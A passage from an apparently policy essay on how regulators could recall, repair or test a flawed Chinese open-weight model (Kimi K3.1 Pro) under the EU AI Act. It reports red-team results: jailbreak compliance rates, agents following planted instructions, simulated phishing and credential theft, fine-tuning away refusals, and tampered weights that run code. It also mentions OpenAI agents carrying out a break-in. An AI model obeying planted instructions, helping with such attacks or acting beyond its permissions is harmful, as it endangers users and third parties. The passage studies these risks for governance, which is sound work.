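*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, by mid-October 2026, the US had not used its export blacklist, the Entity List, against Chinese open-weight developers. In Europe, if Moonshot did not pay a fine, its contracts with cloud companies could give the European Commission something to seize, such as a share of revenue that a cloud company in Frankfurt owes Moonshot.

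Cloud companies in China could keep offering the flawed model, and Europeans could use it over the internet. These companies would not need American chips, because TechNode reports that Huawei has announced support for running K3.1 Pro on its own systems. Ansari assessed twenty ways of governing AI models while they are in use and rated none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself.

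#### Companies that build products

Authorities have the clearest legal power over companies that build the model into their own products. Such a company is normally the provider of an AI system, and national authorities can require it to fix, withdraw or recall a system that presents a risk. A German travel company whose booking assistant runs on K3.1 Pro could switch to another model, install the repaired weights, or add a filter that looks for hidden instructions.

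The authorities first have to find these companies, which may not disclose whose model they use. The American order to remove DeepSeek from federal systems raised the same difficulty. But *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that there was no public evidence that any of the 102 agencies covered by the order had been using DeepSeek, so the order provides little evidence of how well agencies can find a model hidden inside another product.

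From December 2027, when the rules for high-risk systems take effect, a hospital or other organisation that uses such a system will also have to suspend its use if the system poses a risk. Products that run without an internet connection are harder to repair, because the company may have to contact each customer.

#### Private users

The AI Act's duties for users apply only to professional use, so the Commission cannot order hobbyists to delete K3.1 Pro. A public warning would probably reach many of them, and most would want the repair because the flaw exposes their own passwords.

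That would not work for every flaw. If K3.1 Pro gave too much help with writing malicious software, the people most likely to cause harm would have the best reason to keep the old version. They could also run compressed versions on cheaper hardware, or smaller models that others had derived from it. The best possible recall would probably remove the flawed model from large Western cloud companies and most European products, but copies would remain on private machines and on servers in countries that ignored the order.

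### Testing the weights without the developer

One clear advantage of public weights is that a regulator can test them without asking the developer. The AI Office could download K3.1 Pro and fine-tune away its refusals to find out how much the model would help a criminal. With a closed model, the AI Office would need the provider to grant this access.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models in this way in 2025. It ran the weights on its own machines, so the results describe the models themselves and not DeepSeek's servers. Christakis summarises the findings:

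- With 17 well-known jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's models complied with 94–100% of clearly malicious requests. American models complied with 5–12%.
- As agents, DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than leading American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their material.
- In simulations, attackers got DeepSeek V3.1 to send phishing e-mails in 48% of tests, compared with none for GPT-5. They got the most resistant DeepSeek model to try to steal login details in 37% of tests, compared with an average of 4% for the American models.
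- DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models, even when they ran on American machines.

The centre had some interest in the outcome, since it was comparing a Chinese rival with American companies. But anyone can download the same weights and repeat the tests. The security company WithSecure separately found R1 vulnerable to 77% of attacks that used planted instructions, compared with 27% for OpenAI's o1-preview.

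These figures describe models from 2025 and are now mainly of historical interest. Chinese open-weight models have since become much more capable. Outlook Business reports that in 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis rated Kimi K3 about level with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, particularly on complex, multi-step tasks. The DeepSeek results do not show whether Kimi has the same weaknesses, but such weaknesses would do more damage in a model that people trust with longer tasks.

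Like other outside tests, these do not show what the developer knew before release and cover only the version tested. The company Protect AI found no vulnerabilities in the official R1 weights but found altered versions that could run any code on a user's computer as they loaded. The loading instructions on Moonshot's page for K3.1 Pro include a setting that lets the computer run code supplied with the model. The setting is common, but it means users have to trust whoever uploaded their copy.

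### Openness and duties before release

Supporters of open models argue that they also help people defend themselves. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face CEO* that Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate a July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents. The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that work on sensitive private data had to stay on its own machines, and that only open models made this possible. He opposed an American ban on Chinese models in an interview carried by Chinese state radio (总台环球资讯广播, *抱抱脸CEO：在使用中国AI模型问题上 美国不要“自废武功”*, 2026).

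Delangue added that Hugging Face had used a version redistributed by the American company Nvidia, and that Chinese models were completely safe to use in the United States. Running a model locally keeps data away from China, but the 2025 tests found flaws in the weights, which remain wherever the model runs. Delangue also has a business interest, since Chinese models account for 41% of downloads from his site.

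The argument about repair is stronger. If Moonshot refused to fix K3.1 Pro, a European company could train the model to ignore hidden instructions, then publish the new version. Users could do this even if Moonshot no longer existed. With a closed model, they would have to wait for the developer to fix it or stop using it.

The main argument for imposing duties before release is that nobody can fully reverse a release. Moonshot voluntarily removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data before releasing it, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33%.

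Moonshot also offered both K3 and K3.1 Pro through its own service for less than two weeks before publishing the weights. During that time outsiders could test the models, and Moonshot could still have fixed a flaw for every user at once. The AI Act does not set a minimum waiting period or require the Commission's approval before release. A longer interval for models with systemic risk would give testers more time with fairly little downside, since customers could already use the model online.

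A foreign developer may ignore a waiting period as easily as a recall. Regulators can reach many hosting sites and cloud companies, which could help by requiring evidence of testing before they offer a very large model. But people could still get the model from a site that didn't require it, and small developers would struggle if hosts demanded the same evidence from everyone.

The case for duties before release is strongest for abilities that mainly endanger people other than the user, such as hacking, because users have little reason to install a fix that removes such an ability. Publishing the weights carries less risk when a flaw hurts the users themselves, because many will install a fix once someone offers one.
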